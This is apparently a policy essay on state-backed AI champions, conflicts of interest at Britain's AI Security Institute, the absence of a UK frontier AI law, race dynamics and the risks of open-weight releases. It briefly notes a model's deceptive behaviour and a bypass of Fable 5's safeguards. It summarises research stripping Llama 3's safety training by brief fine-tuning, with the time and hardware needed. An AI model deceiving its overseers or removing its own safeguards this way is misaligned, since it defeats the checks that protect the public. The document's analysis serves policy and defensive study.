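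The champions' arguments also helped foreign labs, since any exemption for Mistral's models would also have covered OpenAI's. Two months after the deal, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green members of the European Parliament asked whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Corporate Europe Observatory presents no proof that it had. Germany had used its influence partly to help a company that gave up competing on general models nine months after the deal.

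Mistral probably no longer qualifies for the lighter rules. If Large 4 took 8.2 million GPU hours and each chip did about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, training took roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times the EU's threshold. In July 2025, Mensch joined other European chief executives in calling for a two-year pause in applying the Act. Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models soon afterwards.

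South Korea has backed national champions while regulating AI lightly. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The Act's safety duties for powerful models apply to those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $22,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

### Credits from the companies under test

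Britain has no general-purpose champion to protect, but it has growing ties to the labs that AISI tests. The largest of these ties is the new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million of public money, £100 million in computing and model credits from OpenAI, and up to £100 million from Anthropic in credits, access and technical support.

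Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the two companies are giving no cash. They are giving credits, which the Biosecurity Lab can spend only on the issuing company's models. Honouring a credit probably costs the company less than its face value. After a few years of building its methods around Claude and GPT, the Biosecurity Lab would find it expensive to switch to other models.

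AISI will not receive these credits. But the Cabinet Office houses AISI and is also setting up the Biosecurity Lab, so the ministers who hear AISI's bad news about a model will also want its developer to keep supporting the lab. These interests could conflict directly when AISI tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, because a finding that a model can help might lead to limits on the same biological skills that the lab needs.

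The government has some safeguards. The Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, but the Cabinet Office has not yet given details of the committee, and its announcement includes no rule on conflicts of interest. The government could reduce the problem by publishing the terms of the credits and fixing them for several years, regardless of what AISI finds.

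AISI has a more direct tie to AI companies through its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists both companies among the project's supporters, along with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The research is worthwhile and the companies have good reason to support it, but AISI now shares a project with firms whose products it examines.

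People also move between AI labs and public safety institutes. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI staff below senior leadership earn up to £145,000, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some call a "tour of duty". Someone who expects to return to a lab may hesitate to offend it. Ian Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic, sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest when he took charge of the institute.

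Rishi Sunak, whose government created AISI, later became an adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* notes that he would not advise the company on specific British policies. It also says it was hard to show that everything he had learned in office was out of date.

AISI's publications give little sign that these ties have silenced it. It publicly described Mythos 5's deceptive behaviour, and in October it disagreed with Anthropic about why newer models behaved better. In December, five weeks after the credits were announced, it reported that OpenAI's models had beaten its hardest hacking test. This is weaker evidence, because reporting that a model is extremely capable can also help to sell it. A House of Lords committee had already warned about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the officials who oversee it. Its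 *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) asked for stronger governance and transparency measures at the institute.

### Why Britain still has no frontier AI law

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It has not introduced a bill to create those rules, and its reasons have changed. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying partly to align with the Trump administration. In a Lords debate in June 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament, one peer said that Britain "fears impeding growth" and cites Europe as a warning.

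In October Kanishka Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material may be sued, but it is unlikely to have committed a crime. Copyright law also does little about training abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright law would therefore burden a British champion more than the American labs that sell to Britain.

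Ministers have been more willing to act on cyber security. On 19 October they proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help the government investigate AI-related incidents and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules would follow after consultation. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the clause much more broadly, saying it would let ministers require tests, impose sanctions and inspect foreign developers whose models serve an energy company or data centre.

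A dedicated law on frontier AI looks further away. Andy Burnham set out four principles, including human control and independent verification, but did not commit to legislation, according to Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (1 December 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government wants international agreement through the G20 before it passes a domestic law.

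Five days later Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that Britain could lose its access to frontier models if it passed an AI law. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Guardian report that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access if a regulator is created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

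Reynolds's remarks are the clearest evidence that dependence on foreign labs discourages regulation, because he made the connection himself. They do not show that any lab has threatened to leave. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have another cause. If the AI Act accounts for the whole difference, it affected about one release in 25. Even so, delaying or withholding a single important model could have a large effect, particularly on cyber defenders.

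Ministers could also try to reduce the dependence. Cambridge's ai@cam recommends requiring the technology companies that Britain works with to share knowledge and develop technology jointly. That would not soon give Britain a frontier model of its own, but it could make losing access to a foreign one less of a threat.

### Would more developers make AI safer?

Some AI risk researchers worry that each new developer adds to a race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and care slows it down. In the model, extra teams can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other's progress.

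Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, told the BBC on the day of Reynolds's interview that AI training should pause. Each additional state with a frontier lab would be another government that would have to agree to a pause and might break it.

Having more developers also creates more chances for a dangerous release. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a related problem the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic may act even if the others think it unwise. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 23% with five developers (1 − 0.95⁵) and about 40% with ten.

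Others worry more about one company or government controlling the most powerful AI. Mensch, Macron and Cohere's Aidan Gomez all make versions of this argument, though Mensch and Gomez would profit if it were accepted. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most prominent voices on AI risk, has less to gain. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he proposed a network of non-profit labs under multinational democratic oversight, partly to prevent such a concentration of power. His proposal is closer to the shared lab than to a commercial champion, and he also wanted strict controls on the labs.

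In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a leader seize power without the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always required. They want several institutions to share access to the strongest systems so that none can use them secretly. A national champion in France or Canada would spread power between countries, but it could concentrate power within its own country if the head of government controlled the lab and nobody else could inspect it. A champion in the United Arab Emirates would answer to a government that voters cannot remove.

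Both arguments apply mainly to developers that reach the frontier. Mistral's models are too weak to make OpenAI hurry or to limit American power much. Leicht's shared lab would do more of both. Any lead it gained would be brief, giving its managers a strong reason to shorten safety tests. The safety argument for such a lab therefore depends on whether its government owners would accept losing the lead in order to finish those tests.

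### The champions' safety records

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish policies for handling severe risks from their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had policies by then. So did Cohere, whose policy focuses on the risks its business customers face, and South Korea's Naver, which planned to reassess its most advanced models every three months. Mistral had also signed the commitments but missed the deadline.

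The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk, asks outside experts to grade companies on their safety practices. The December 2025 grades covered eight companies, all American or Chinese.

| Developer | Safety policy by February 2025 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C |
| Cohere | Yes | Not rated |
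| Naver | Yes | Not rated |
| Mistral | No | Not rated |
| LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage | Had not signed the commitments | Not rated |

The French non-profit SaferAI rated Mistral's risk management "very weak" in October 2024. Anthropic came first, with 2.2 out of 5. SaferAI later scored the 12 policies that companies had published since the Seoul summit, including those of Cohere and Naver, and none got more than 35%. The American labs are ahead of the champions on these measures, but their scores are also low.

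Tests of a company's models can show whether the safeguards described in its published policy work. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, an American security company, reported that two of Mistral's image-reading models were at least 18 times as likely as leading American models to give dangerous information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The result is weak evidence about Large 4, because Enkrypt sells protection against such failures and Mistral has since replaced the tested models.

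Reviewers start with the most capable developers, so a missing grade is not evidence that a developer is careless. But without grades, a government has little information when it decides whether to fund a champion. It could require a published policy and outside testing as conditions of funding. These would cost little compared with the chips, and in Britain AISI could do the tests.

### A model nobody can recall

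When researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could switch the model off, add a filter and bring it back. Mistral cannot do that with Large 4, because anyone may already have a copy. The European Commission can order a recall, but the order would apply only to the developer and companies that still offer the model, and would not remove copies from private computers.

Safeguards in an open-weight model are also easy to remove. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 by training the model a little further. This took one minute on a single chip for the smaller version and 30 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter version. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore assume that some users will have the model without its safeguards.

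A developer can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from AISI, removed text related to biological threats before training several small models. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, even with further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Filtering hacking knowledge would be harder, because many of the same skills help programmers write and repair ordinary software.

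State backing makes it harder to decide whether to publish a model. The government would be paying for the model, promoting it as a national achievement and judging whether it was safe to release. A minister who had spent several years and several billion pounds on it would find a last-minute warning from AISI very unwelcome. The government would also be paying partly for openness, because an open model is a dependable fallback that nobody can withdraw.

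The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases among the gaps in British law. Narayan acknowledged the limits of national action in his October speech, saying that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island". Restraining British developers would not stop Chinese labs from publishing their models.

The extra danger from a state-backed model depends on what attackers can already download. Apertus adds very little danger, since stronger models were available before it came out. A public model that led all other open-weight models in biology or hacking would add a great deal, and a shared lab at the frontier could face this risk with every release. Its owners could offer access through an API first, let several safety institutes attack the model, and publish the weights only once similar abilities were available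 elsewhere. Alternatively, they could give the weights only to approved ministries, hospitals and power companies, which would preserve the fallback but leave outside researchers less able to check the model. A theft from any of those organisations could still put the weights permanently beyond the owners' control.
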